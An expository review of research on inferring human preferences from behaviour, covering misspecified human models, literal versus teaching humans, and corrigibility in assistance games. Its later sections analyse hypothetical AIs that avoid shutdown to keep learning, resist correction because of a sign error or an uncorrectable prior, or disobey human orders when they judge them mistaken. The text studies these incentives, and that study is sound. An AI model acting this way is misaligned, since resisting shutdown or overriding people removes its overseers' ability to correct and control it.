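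Shah and colleagues assumed that a person plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't rule out a person who has the opposite rewards and plans to minimize them, so they added one of two further assumptions. In the first version, they gave the robot the true rewards for 7,000 of the tasks. It learned the planner from these and then inferred the rewards for the other 1,000. In the second, they gave the robot no rewards but assumed that people were close to optimal. They first trained its network to imitate a perfect planner and then adjusted it to fit the person's behavior.

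They scored each method by planning perfectly for the inferred rewards and measuring how much of the maximum true reward this earned. Averaging their results for the six kinds of people without noise and the six with noise gives:

| Method | People without noise | People with noise | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal people | 87% | 47% | 67% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann-rational people | 75% | 85% | 80% |
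| Planner learned from known rewards | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| Planner learned by starting close to optimal | 87% | 86% | 86% |
| Planner learned with neither assumption | 3% | 3% | 3% |
| Exact planner for an optimal person | 96% | 48% | 72% |

With neither assumption, the robot got almost no reward. Shah told Filan that this is roughly what it would get with a random reward function, and that the impossibility result "really does affect things". With either assumption, learning the planner did better on average than assuming the wrong one. Shah had expected known rewards to help much more than the assumption that people are nearly optimal, and was surprised by how small the difference was.

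Shah and colleagues concluded that the neural network's inaccuracy far outweighed the benefit of learning biases. They based this on results for the optimal person, for whom an exact planner scored 98% and the planner learned from known rewards scored 87%. Their full results support a narrower conclusion. The exact planner did better with people who made no random errors, even if they were biased, but it did so badly with people who did make them that both learned planners beat it overall.

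The network's inaccuracy turned out to be temporary. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) use no planner. They train a network to predict rewards directly from behavior, using examples labeled with the true rewards. On the same grid test, the network scored close to the maximum for every kind of person. In a simulation of a robot arm, they gave the network only gestures toward the place where an object belonged, with no attempt to pick the object up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true rewards.

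Schwarzer and colleagues prove that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this method approaches the best inference possible from the behavior, however biased that behavior is. The proof holds only if people behave the same way when the method is used as they did in the training examples. When the reward labels did not cover every situation the robot could reach, the network sometimes inferred rewards that the robot could exploit without doing the task.

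The designers knew the true goal in the lander game, on the grid and in the robot simulation. Nobody has a list of true rewards for designing a city or running a company, and a model of people's errors learned from a game may not carry over to such work. Shah and colleagues call it a strong assumption that people have the same biases in different tasks. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) questions another common assumption, that a person's policy stays fixed over time. It tries to infer the reward function of someone who is still learning, without assuming that they are noisily optimal.

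### Evidence from outside behavior

A robot could also look at how people reach their decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who must call or fold. She may want to win money, or she may want to lose to flatter an opponent she is attracted to. She calls. This makes sense if she wants money and judges from the cards that she will probably win. It makes equal sense if she wants to lose and judges from her opponent's confidence that his hand is even better. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and her call does not show which one she has.

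The steps in her thinking can distinguish the two cases. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from her opponent's manner and calls if it is below half. Brain data might therefore distinguish cases that behavior cannot, but only if researchers can identify which brain activity represents her estimate, and identifying it requires further assumptions.

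Speech is easier to obtain, but it is also a kind of action, so the theorem applies to it too. Someone who says "I wish I had started earlier" may regret the delay or may only want to sound conscientious. Assuming that people usually mean what they say would rule out many strange explanations, but it would still leave errors, since people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. Cognitive science can estimate the typical size of many biases, but its experiments already rely on judgments about what the participants wanted.

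In the interview with Filan, Shah doubted that the 2019 method would matter for aligning very advanced AI, and expected such systems to rely mostly on other evidence. An AI designing a city could read books on planning, study earlier cities and survey the future residents. It could also show its plans to the person in charge, explain the preferences it had assumed and change the plans if those were wrong. Shah thought that watching people attempt the task would supply much less than a fifth of what the AI needed to know.

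## How much error in the human model can be tolerated

A robot that learns about people from books, surveys and conversation will still get some things wrong. If a slightly wrong human model produces a slightly wrong objective, better psychology will steadily produce better assistants. Skalse and Abate (2024) warn in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a slightly wrong model can produce a completely wrong objective, the problem may be "practically insurmountable". Alice's procrastination doesn't show what small errors do, because that robot's model was wrong by 50 percentage points.

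### A rare quirk that misleads the robot

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied robots that choose the θ under which the observed actions are most probable. They measured the error in the human model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the person's real policy:

D = Σ P(a) log(P(a) / M(a))

Here P(a) is the real probability of action a and M(a) is its probability in the model. D is zero only if the two are always equal.

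Their negative result covers every task with a continuous range of actions. For any assumed model, any set of observations and any limit on D, however small, there is a possible person who stays within the limit but for whom the squared error in the robot's estimate of θ is more than half the largest possible.

In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. People with θ near 0 like low numbers, and people with θ near 1 like high ones. The robot assumes that the person is Boltzmann-rational. This is almost right, but a person with θ below 0.001 is about a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from one tiny interval. Suppose the interval is a trillionth wide and lies at 0.99. Such a person picks from it about once in 1,700 tries, and D is only about 0.01. If the robot's one observation comes from this interval, it sees a high number and concludes that θ is near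 1, whereas someone who knew about the quirk would conclude that θ is near 0.

This is a worst case, and Hong and colleagues think it is unlikely in practice. They had to place the quirk exactly where the data fell, and the data do not represent what the person usually does.

### When the error stays in proportion

Their positive result needs a condition on how behavior changes with θ. For each action, the logarithm of its probability must curve downward as θ varies, at a rate of at least some positive number c. It then has at most one peak. People who already prefer chocolate to vanilla, for instance, should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this condition, the inferred value θ̃ satisfies

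E[‖θ̃ − θ‖²] ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is now an average over the situations the person actually meets.

With plenty of data, no model predicts people better on average than their own policy does, so the best-fitting θ̃ can beat the true θ by at most D in average log-likelihood. The curvature condition makes the true θ worse than the best fit by at least c/2 times the squared distance between them, so that squared distance cannot exceed 2D/c.

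Because the bound applies to the squared error, the error itself shrinks more slowly than D. If c is 1 and D is 0.02, the typical error is at most 0.2. To halve that limit, researchers have to reduce D to a quarter of its value.

Hong and colleagues also bound D for particular biases. If the person discounts the future by γ* and the model assumes γ̃, then

D ≤ 2 |A| R_max × |γ̃ − γ*| / ((1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*))

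where |A| is the number of actions and R_max is the largest reward. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.95, this allows D to be as high as 100, which is too large to guarantee anything useful. The formula shows that the error disappears as the two discount factors converge, but not that it is small at realistic distances.

The condition can also fail in ordinary tasks. In one small grid, moving up was the best choice only when θ was below 4 or above 6, so the probability of moving up had two peaks as θ varied.

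### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested how the two kinds of error are related on three grids. A simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or cross dangerous ground to a goal worth a larger amount, θ. Each move had a 30% chance of going in the wrong direction. Some of the simulated people underestimated this chance, and others cared too little about later rewards. The robot assumed they had neither bias. As the bias grew, the error in the robot's estimate of θ rose less than in proportion to D.

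They found the same pattern in a version of Lunar Lander in which the unknown θ was the position of the landing pad and the simulated pilots either misjudged the engines or had not finished learning to fly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* suggests why learners may be harder to interpret in general. It shows that if the robot knows only that the learner's average shortfall eventually disappears, it generally cannot infer the full reward function, because the learner need not show how they rank the worse options. If the learner is Boltzmann-rational, the error has a limit that depends on how often they visit each situation.

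The final test used flights by ten people, who tended to neglect gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate the group and treated it as the true human policy. They then gave the robot a series of human models that mixed this policy with near-perfect flying. The error in θ shrank as the mixture got closer to the human policy, and small changes in the model never caused large changes in the error.

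This is the best evidence that ordinary errors stay small, but the setting was favorable. Each task had only one unknown number. The robot's models also improved by moving straight toward the right answer, whereas researchers who don't know the right answer may correct one bias and leave another that the first had masked.

Large errors in the model can still do serious damage, as they did when Chan and colleagues had a robot treat biased people as Boltzmann-rational.

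### Guarantees for every possible objective

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) asks for a stricter guarantee. Let f be the assumed human model, which turns a reward function into a policy, and let g be the way the person really behaves. A person with reward function R follows the policy g(R). A robot with unlimited data learns this policy exactly and settles on some R̂ with

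f(R̂) = g(R)

The model f is *robust to misspecification* with g if R̂ is equivalent to R for every possible R. The definition also requires that R̂ is equivalent to R when f is correct, that f and g differ, and that every policy g produces is possible under f.

Skalse and Abate use "equivalent" in two senses. Two reward functions are equivalent in the weaker sense if they have the same best policies, and in the stronger sense if they rank all policies in the same order.

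They examine the optimal and Boltzmann-rational models and a third, *maximum causal entropy*. In the third model, people maximize their reward plus a bonus for keeping their choices random, and a weight α sets the size of the bonus. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) extends the analysis to small errors. The table combines the results:

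| What is wrong | Optimal | Boltzmann-rational | Maximum causal entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The amount of randomness (β or α) | Does not apply | Same ranking of policies | Same ranking of policies |
| The pattern of mistakes, though the best action is still the most common | No guarantee | Same best policies | No guarantee in general |
| The discount factor, even slightly | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
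| The effects of actions, even slightly | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |
| The observed policy, even slightly | No guarantee | No guarantee | No guarantee |

The Boltzmann model is therefore less restrictive than it looks. People's mistakes can follow any pattern, as long as they take every action sometimes and the best one most often.

A wrong β is harmless here, even though changing β from 1 to 4 changed the drink in the kitchen example. That robot saw one action and had fixed values for the drinks. Suppose instead that it watches for years, sees the person go to the coffee machine on 88% of mornings, and can infer any values. With β = 1 it infers that coffee is worth 2 more than tea, and with β = 4 it infers 0.5 more, so it makes coffee either way.

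### A discount factor that is wrong by 0.01

The same kitchen shows how a wrong discount factor causes trouble. Suppose instant coffee is ready now and worth 10, while ground coffee is worth 12 but takes n minutes. The person multiplies the value of a drink by 0.90 for each minute of waiting. The robot assumes 0.91. It knows what instant coffee is worth and has watched long enough to learn exactly how strongly the person prefers one option. It then infers that ground coffee is worth

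12 × (0.90 / 0.91)ⁿ

| Wait for ground coffee | Inferred value | Drink the robot serves if both are ready |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 11.4 | Ground |
| 17 minutes | 9.9 | Instant |
| 30 minutes | 8.6 | Instant |

The robot mistakes some of the person's impatience for a dislike of ground coffee. This error grows with the length of the wait the robot learned from.

In 2023, Skalse and Abate expected that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct reward function. In 2024, they showed that this fails in the worst case. They measured the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0, if the two functions rank all policies in the same order, to 1, if they rank them in the opposite order. However small the error in the assumed discount factor, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same holds for errors about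 the effects of actions. The theorems require only mild conditions, which all three human models meet.

The cause is the potential h(s), which behavior leaves undetermined even when the human model is right. The potential adds reward for entering a state and subtracts it for leaving, and these cancel only if the robot and the person use the same discount factor γ. If the robot assumes 0.91 and the true factor is 0.90, a reward of 0.01 × h(s′) for entering state s′ is left over. If h(s′) is 1,000, the leftover reward is 10, which can outweigh what the person wants. The robot's data do not rule out this reward function.

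Small changes in the policy can do even more damage. With β = 1, someone who likes coffee 0.02 more than tea goes to the machine on 50.5% of mornings, and someone with exactly the opposite preference goes on 49.5%, a difference of only one percentage point. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous human model, including the Boltzmann and maximum-entropy models, can guarantee any distance below 1 when the policy is slightly off.

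The distance doesn't measure how much is at stake. If the person really is almost indifferent, they lose only 0.02 by getting the wrong drink. But a half-asleep person (β = 0.01) who likes coffee 2 more than tea also goes to the machine on 50.5% of mornings, and they lose 2 by getting the wrong drink.

### Why the two sets of results differ

Hong and colleagues found that the error disappears as the discount factors converge, while Skalse and Abate found no guarantee, however close the factors are. The results are compatible because they cover different sets of objectives. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee that holds for every reward function, including those with very large potentials. Hong and colleagues assume that a single θ fits best and that each action's probability has a single peak, and their experiments excluded potentials.

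Skalse and Abate object that the 2022 work never establishes whether the single-peak condition holds in typical cases. They also reject its measure of distance, because a reward function and its reverse can be very close under it if all their values are small. Hong and colleagues acknowledge both limitations and warn that someone who relies on their bound when the condition fails could make a catastrophic mistake without knowing it.

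Skalse and Abate accept that their results might not apply to a restricted set of reward functions. For example, if only one transition between states can earn a reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best. The designer then has to be sure that the true objective is in the restricted set. A prior that makes huge potentials improbable would also help, but it would not be a guarantee.

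The theorems therefore show what can go wrong but not how often it does. A designer who wants to prove that an assistant is safe has to deal with the worst cases, but the experiments are somewhat reassuring for one who wants a useful assistant for a narrow task.

### Is the person teaching or just acting?

In an assistance game, the robot may be wrong about whether the person chooses actions partly to inform it, an error that ordinary IRL does not have. A person who chooses actions this way is *pedagogic*, and one who acts as if alone is *literal*. A *pragmatic* robot assumes that people are pedagogic, and a literal robot assumes that they are literal.

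*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning whether it may walk on grass. If grass is forbidden, everyone uses the pavement. If grass is allowed, a literal person chooses either at random, while a pedagogic person walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. When an initially undecided robot sees someone on the pavement, a literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, becomes 67% sure that grass is forbidden. A pragmatic robot, which assumes the person is pedagogic, becomes certain. If the person is in fact pedagogic, the literal robot is only less sure than it could be. But if the person is literal and grass is allowed, the pragmatic robot is wrongly certain that grass is forbidden.

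They prove that this asymmetry holds in every game with a shared reward. Write U(person, robot) for the reward a pair earns. Then

U(pedagogic, pragmatic) ≥ U(pedagogic, literal) ≥ U(literal, literal) ≥ U(literal, pragmatic)

The proof has one step for each inequality:

1. The pragmatic robot's policy is the best response to a pedagogic person, so the literal robot cannot do better with that person.
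2. The pedagogic person's policy is designed for a literal robot, and by definition works at least as well with it as acting literally does.
3. The literal robot's policy is the best response to a literal person, so the pragmatic robot cannot do better with that person.

The literal robot therefore has the better worst case. Which robot is better on average depends on how many people teach and how bad each mistake is, and the ranking includes neither.

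### What real teachers did

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from 60 people whom Mark Ho and colleagues had recruited online. Participants moved around a grid toward a goal worth 10 points, and each point earned them two cents. Each of the three tile colors was either safe or lost them 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Some participants played only for themselves. The others knew that a learner would watch them and then play on another grid, and that they would receive the learner's points as a bonus. These participants often visited several safe colors or walked in loops over safe tiles.

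The robots had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. As the proof predicts, a pragmatic robot watching people who played for themselves did significantly worse than a literal robot watching people who taught. But when people were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pragmatic one. The difference was not statistically significant, though the pragmatic robot should have had a clear advantage.

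Part of the explanation is that people teach in different ways. The literal model better described about 90% of those who played for themselves, but the pedagogic model better described only 70% of those who taught. In simulations with this mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, but it still beat the literal robot, whose accuracy hardly changed. Milli and Dragan conclude that real people must have departed from the model in other, unknown ways, and that the literal robot handled these better.

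They tried giving the pragmatic robot a model that mixed literal and pedagogic behavior. It predicted the teachers far better, but the robot's guesses did not improve. A small example, restated here for the kitchen, shows how this can happen. The person wants coffee on three mornings, and goes to the machine twice and waits once. They want tea on six mornings, and fill the kettle four times and wait twice. Two human models differ only in what they assume about tea:

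| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P(wait \| wants tea) | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| P(fill kettle \| wants tea) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Probability of all nine actions, given the goals | 0.33% | 0.08% |
| Probability of all nine goals, given the actions | 12.5% | 14.8% |

Model 1 matches the person's behavior exactly and predicts it four times as well as Model 2, but Model 2 is better at inferring what they want. Both models start from equal odds of coffee and tea, although the person wanted tea twice as often, and Model 2's mistake about waiting happens to offset this mistake in the prior. With the right prior, Model 1 would be better at both. Improving one part of a robot's model can therefore make its conclusions worse if another part is still wrong.

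*Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) finds a related mismatch in robots that train with simulated people in highway driving and object handovers. No standard measure of how well the simulated people matched real behavior consistently identified which ones produced better robots.

### A reply based on control

Lazarski and Fisac replied in July 2026 that a pragmatic robot gives people more control, even if its model of them is inaccurate. In their example, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks. They have stacked two, and each will place one more. A wide shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

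Let b be the robot's prior probability that the person wants the wide shape. The person places a block at the side, which is the most informative thing they can do if they want it. A literal robot reasons that someone who wants the wide shape always does this, while someone who wants the tall one does it half the time, since the order does not matter. Its new belief is

b / (b + (1 − b) / 2) = 2b / (1 + b)

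If b is 0.25, the belief rises only to 0.4. The robot still thinks the tall shape is more likely, so it places its block on top and completes the tall shape. If the person starts with the top instead, the robot is certain that they want the tall shape and places its block at the side. The result is a tall shape either way, and this holds whenever b is below 1/3, however rational the robot assumes the person to be. The example allows only these two moves, so the person has no way to object.

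A pedagogic person who wants the tall shape would place a block on top, because that leaves no doubt. So when the person places a block at the side, a pragmatic robot's belief that they want the wide shape rises to 1 from any prior above zero. Lazarski and Fisac call the robot corrigible because one move is enough to correct its belief about the goal. This meaning of the word doesn't cover whether the robot accepts shutdown.

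They prove that one round of such reasoning gives an optimal pair of strategies under two main conditions. The best actions for teaching each goal must not be the best for teaching any other. Teaching must also not reduce the reward below what the human and robot would earn if the robot had known the goal from the start. The block task meets both conditions, but the office-supply game does not, because someone who slightly prefers staples has to give up 0.02 in reward to show how slight the preference is.

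The proof also assumes that both players are almost perfectly rational, and the order in which they approach perfect rationality matters. The pedagogic person imagines a literal robot that sometimes makes mistakes. Those mistakes give someone who wants the tall shape a reason to be clear, since a fully reliable literal robot would build it after either move. In the block task with b = 0.25, suppose the person's β is 10. If the imagined robot's β is 1, a block at the side raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the wide shape to 99%. If the imagined robot's β is also 10, the same block raises that belief to only 32%, and the pragmatic robot builds the wrong shape, as the literal robot does.

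When the signals do work, the block task also shows what each robot risks. If 25% of people want the wide shape, the average rewards are:

| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal person | 1.5 | 1.25 |
| Pedagogic person | 1.5 | 2 |

These follow Milli and Dragan's ranking, and the literal robot has the better worst case. But the pragmatic robot does better on average if more than a third of people teach, because it gains 0.5 when they do and loses only 0.25 when they don't. If 70% teach, it averages about 1.78, compared with 1.5 for the literal robot. Lazarski and Fisac did not test this with real people, and in Milli and Dragan's data the pragmatic robot's predicted advantage disappeared when real people taught it.

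## Whether people can still correct a machine whose human model is wrong

A wrong human model would matter much less if people could always stop the machine and repair it. In the one-round off-switch game, a robot that is unsure of its goal lets a person decide whether to switch it off, because it can learn about the goal from that decision. Critics reply that a capable AI could get the same information without letting anyone switch it off.

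### The sixth option

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that initially gives a probability of one third to each of three possible objectives, U₁, U₂ and U₃. No outcome is close to the best under all three. The AI believes that human behavior reflects the right objective, so if U₂ is right, it expects whatever people achieve on their own to be fairly good under U₂.

The AI comes to favor U₁ and starts working toward it, but then its programmers walk toward the off switch. The AI concludes that U₁ is wrong and considers U₂ and U₃ equally likely. Arbital first gives it five policies to choose from, then adds a sixth. Suppose pursuing the right objective scores 100, pursuing a wrong one scores 0, a compromise between U₂ and U₃ scores 55 under either, and leaving people to themselves scores 60.

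| Policy | Average value |
|---|---|
| 1. Continue with U₁ | 0 |
| 2. Switch to U₂ | 50 |
| 3. Switch to U₃ | 50 |
| 4. Pursue the best compromise between U₂ and U₃ | 55 |
| 5. Shut down and leave the rest to people | 60 |
| 6. Avoid shutdown, learn which objective is right, then pursue it | 100, minus the cost of learning |

Shutting down is the best of the first five. People are less capable than the AI, but they aim at the right target. If c is the outcome of the compromise, and v₂ and v₃ are what people would achieve if U₂ or U₃ were right, the AI prefers shutdown to the compromise when

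½U₂(c) + ½U₃(c) < ½U₂(v₂) + ½U₃(v₃)

A longer list of possible objectives makes it easier for people to be competent enough that the AI prefers shutdown. If the list has 100 equally likely objectives with nothing in common, a guess has only a 1% chance of being right, so people would not have to be very competent. If the list has only paperclips and staples, filling the universe with half of each would probably score higher than anything people would do.

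The sixth policy changes the result. Unless learning lowers the payoff by more than 40, the robot does better by staying on. Its uncertainty gives it a reason to seek information from people, but shutting down is a poor way to use that information. This doesn't show up in the one-round game because the robot has nothing left to do after the decision. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both the robot's uncertainty and its other sources of information.

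If the AI can predict that it will later want to act without interference, it has a reason to protect its ability to do so even before it finishes learning. It also has a reason to resist if people try to change the rule by which it learns, because the new rule would lead it to an objective that is wrong according to the current one.

Designers might try to block the sixth policy by making the AI believe it can't learn more about its objective. Arbital argues that this also removes the AI's reason to defer. The AI defers because it expects people to act differently depending on which objective is right, so it can learn by watching them. If people would do the same thing under every objective, and that would work well, the AI could probably do it better. If no observation can show which objective is right, the AI will maximize the average of the remaining objectives as it would a fixed goal.

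To defer for the reason its designers want, the AI would have to believe that its conclusions will be wrong even after considering everything, including people's attempts to stop it. Arbital compares this to a puzzle in decision theory called Death in Damascus. Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever city he chooses, Damascus or Aleppo, so deciding on either city gives him a reason to choose the other. It is an open question whether any theory of such decisions can help to design a machine that accepts correction.

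### The 2022 exchange

Astral Codex Ten illustrated the argument with an AI that is certain people want the universe filled with paperclips but unsure which color they prefer. When people try to switch it off, it asks for their favorite color. They answer "red", and it kills them and makes red paperclips. Russell and Yudkowsky then disagreed about what the example shows.

Russell blamed a prior that rules out every other objective. He argued that an AI that starts from a weak prior and can still learn would act cautiously, ask permission and observe more. Yudkowsky replied that an AI doesn't need to be certain to stop exploring. In his view, it stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would settle its remaining doubts, and it can predict when that will happen.

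Suppose an AI is 99% sure of an objective under which its plan is worth 100, and gives 1% to an objective under which the plan is worth −1,000. Going ahead is worth 89 on average. If people's reactions would reveal the right objective, asking first is worth 99, because the AI can drop the plan if it turns out to be harmful. The AI should therefore ask unless asking itself reduces the value by more than 10. But if its human model implies that people would object equally often under both objectives, the AI can't learn anything from their reactions and has no reason to ask. It then goes ahead even if the second objective is the right one, although it still gives that objective a probability of 1%.

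Russell also applied the off-switch result to the sixth policy. Staying on to observe is an action like any other, so the AI can propose it and let people decide. It has a reason to do this whenever it isn't sure they would agree, for example because it is using scarce resources or blocking train tracks. Russell also asked what the issue would be if further observation were guaranteed to be harmless.

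In Yudkowsky's scenario, watching people does no damage, but it prepares the AI to pursue the wrong objective afterward. The AI expects pursuing that objective to be good for people, so it considers the observation helpful too. An AI that is sure people will agree also gains nothing by asking them, so any disadvantage to asking is enough to make it act without doing so.

The third point concerned small errors. Suppose the prior excludes the true objective but includes one that is 0.1% off, meaning that maximizing it gives people at least 99.9% of the value they could have had. Russell thought the result would probably still be far better than what people could achieve unaided. Yudkowsky answered that with any learning rule anyone knows how to state, the AI would end up with an objective so far from human values that maximizing it would destroy everything people care about.

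Astral Codex Ten had claimed that the shutdown problem remains even if the AI's objective is only 0.1% different from the human one. Russell's 0.1% is a difference in results, so the two claims are compatible. An objective that included 999 of the 1,000 things people need but left out breathable air would be 0.1% off by a count of items, yet an AI that maximized it could kill everyone. Russell's condition excludes that objective. Russell didn't explain how a designer could check that the condition holds, and Yudkowsky didn't prove that every known rule fails as badly as he said.

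Astral Codex Ten concluded that Russell's replies make sense unless the AI could end up with a model of what people want that is wrong and can't be corrected, in which case Yudkowsky's replies make sense.

### How an error becomes uncorrectable

A prior of zero is the simplest way to make an error permanent, but the human model can have nearly the same effect. A discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a post about when assistance games let people switch off a robot, describes an AI convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person says, "please no give me chocolate," the AI may decide that they are embarrassed by their plain taste and that it knows them better than they know themselves.

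Suppose the AI is 99% sure that a person prefers vanilla, and thinks that 90% of vanilla lovers and 90% of chocolate lovers would ask for chocolate. The two likelihoods cancel in Bayes' rule, so after 1,000 requests for chocolate the AI is still 99% sure that the person prefers vanilla. If it thinks that vanilla lovers, out of embarrassment, ask for chocolate slightly more often than chocolate lovers do, each request makes it more confident that the person prefers vanilla.

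Even a fairly sensible human model can limit what one correction achieves. Lazarski and Fisac give a general formula for a literal robot that assumes people are almost perfectly rational. If an action is one of k equally good choices under the true goal and one of m under a rival goal, seeing it multiplies the odds in favor of the true goal by m/k. In their block-building task, m is 2 and k is 1, so a robot that starts with odds of 10 to 1 against the true goal ends with odds of 5 to 1 against it. With more moves, the person might find an action that makes sense only under the true goal.

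### Would the AI be wrong to refuse?

Now suppose that one of the three objectives in the table is what people really want and that the AI's human model is correct. The AI still chooses the sixth policy, but people now get nearly 100 instead of 60, so they would be wrong to switch it off. Defenders of assistance games can therefore say that the problem is a bad prior or a bad human model, and that an AI with false beliefs is dangerous under almost any approach. They can also point out that some human preferences are very easy to learn. An AI that was realistically uncertain about what people want would hardly doubt that they want to stay alive.

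Critics accept part of this. Arbital says that if designers knew how to write a prior that reliably led to human values, they could let the AI improve itself at any speed. Yudkowsky told Russell that a perfect learning rule would produce an aligned "sovereign", meaning an AI so good that nobody would need to stop it. But people want an off switch in case they have failed to write such a rule. He added that if one line of code were missing, the AI would not let them put it back.

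This seems to me the stronger side of the argument on safety, because a backup that works only when the main system does is of little use.

A more hopeful possibility is that AI systems will take a long time to learn everything. Cognitive science might then improve quickly enough to keep each generation's best guess about human values good enough to act on, especially if AI does much of the research. Competition makes this less likely if developers select systems more for getting things done than for holding accurate beliefs. If researchers did have a prior that allowed a system to learn human preferences well, they could let the system learn first and inspect its conclusions before giving it any power to act.

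### A sign error

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) uses a small game to show how a programming mistake can remove a machine's incentive to shut down. The machine chooses between a safe action, which is always worth 1, and a risky one, which is worth 2 − 52θ. θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. The person knows θ and tells the machine which action to take.

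In 10% of cases, the machine's program contains a sign error, and it believes that the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. This is more than 1 for both values of θ, so the faulty machine takes the risky action whatever the person orders. If the person gives the best possible orders, the results are:

| Program | θ | Probability | Action | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 45% | Risky | 2 |
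| Correct | 1 | 45% | Safe | 1 |
| Sign error | 0 | 5% | Risky | 2 |
| Sign error | 1 | 5% | Risky | −50 |

The last row contributes −2.5 to the average, which outweighs the other rows combined and brings the total to −1.05, so people would do better not to build the machine.

Carey then adds a shutdown option after the machine has chosen the risky action but before the harm occurs. The option doesn't help, because when θ is 1, the faulty machine calculates a reward of 54 for continuing and 0 for shutting down. Learning more about θ cannot change its choice, since the error is in the formula that turns θ into a reward.

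The result changes if programmers hard-code the machine to obey a shutdown order. The person can then always order the safe action first and shutdown second. A correct machine takes the safe action and earns 1, while a faulty one starts the risky action, then shuts down when ordered and earns 0. The average is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9.

The machine in this game gives no probability to its formula being wrong. Suppose instead that the faulty machine gave a 10% probability to the correct formula and 90% to its own, and assumed that people give the wrong order 0.5% of the time. Under its own formula, ordering the safe action would always be a mistake. A single such order would therefore raise the probability of the correct formula to about 92%, and the machine would then value the risky action at about −43 and obey. This supports Russell's view that a broad enough prior makes errors correctable,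 but the approach works only for errors that designers have thought to include in the prior. Carey argues that a machine would need to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that Bayesian reasoning over so many possibilities is intractable.

Hard-coding has its own weakness. If the faulty machine can reach its goal by a route that avoids the shutdown option, it takes that route, and the average reward is negative again. Carey considers two ways to adjust the machine's rewards:

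- A large reward for shutting down makes the faulty machine stop, but it makes the correct machine stop too, so people gain nothing from either.
- Under "utility indifference", shutting down earns the machine whatever it would have expected from continuing. This works if avoiding the button costs slightly more than leaving it alone. It fails if avoiding the button brings a small benefit, for instance because the machine can use the button's parts for something else.

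If the machine is exactly indifferent between obeying and disobeying, its choice is undefined, and a rule that it obey in every tie would make it defer so often that it lost its autonomy. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately and that works even if the rest of the system contains large errors. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thought it quite feasible to describe such a system within the CIRL framework but did not do so.

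### When a robot should disobey

A robot that always obeys can also miss out on reward. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The paper measures the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows the order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the extra reward it earns compared with always obeying. The advantage can be positive only if the robot sometimes disobeys.

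With a correct model, the best robot never does worse on average than an obedient one, because it can always choose to follow the order. It is completely obedient only if the person never makes a mistake. Otherwise it learns θ from the orders and eventually follows only the ones that are best for the person. If 70% of someone's orders are the best available, the robot eventually obeys 70% of them. People who make more mistakes gain more from such a robot in the long run, but the robot takes longer to learn from them.

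Milli and colleagues then gave the robot wrong models. One robot used no prior, only the *maximum-likelihood* estimate, which is the θ that makes the orders so far most probable. As in the kitchen example with years of data, this robot picks the same action even if it is wrong about how noisy the person's choices are. The "optimal" robot, which also uses a prior, can choose differently if it makes this mistake, because the noise level determines how much weight it gives the orders relative to the prior.

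Mistakes about what people value do more damage. In simulations with ten actions, a robot that considered irrelevant features was too obedient but still earned more than a blindly obedient one. A robot that lacked relevant features was not obedient enough, and sometimes earned less than it would have by obeying. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving robots too many features rather than too few.

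### A test for a wrong model

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" also proposes a way for the robot to notice missing features. After receiving only one order, a maximum-likelihood robot will follow it if any value of θ would make that order the best one, so if the robot would often reject first orders, its model is probably missing something.

A robot can serve a small weak coffee, a large strong one, or a medium one halfway between them. It assumes that a coffee's value is a weighted sum of size and strength, with weights θ. The medium coffee's value is always the average of the other two, so it can never be the single best choice. A person orders the medium because it is the only one that comes with a lid. The robot has no feature for lids, so no θ explains the order, and the robot would serve one of the other coffees.

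The test has three steps:

1. For a fixed number of rounds, the robot obeys every order.
2. For each order, it calculates what it would have done if that order were the only one it had ever received.
3. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts to use its own judgment. If not, it continues to obey.

In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this robot earned more than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing and did as well when none were.

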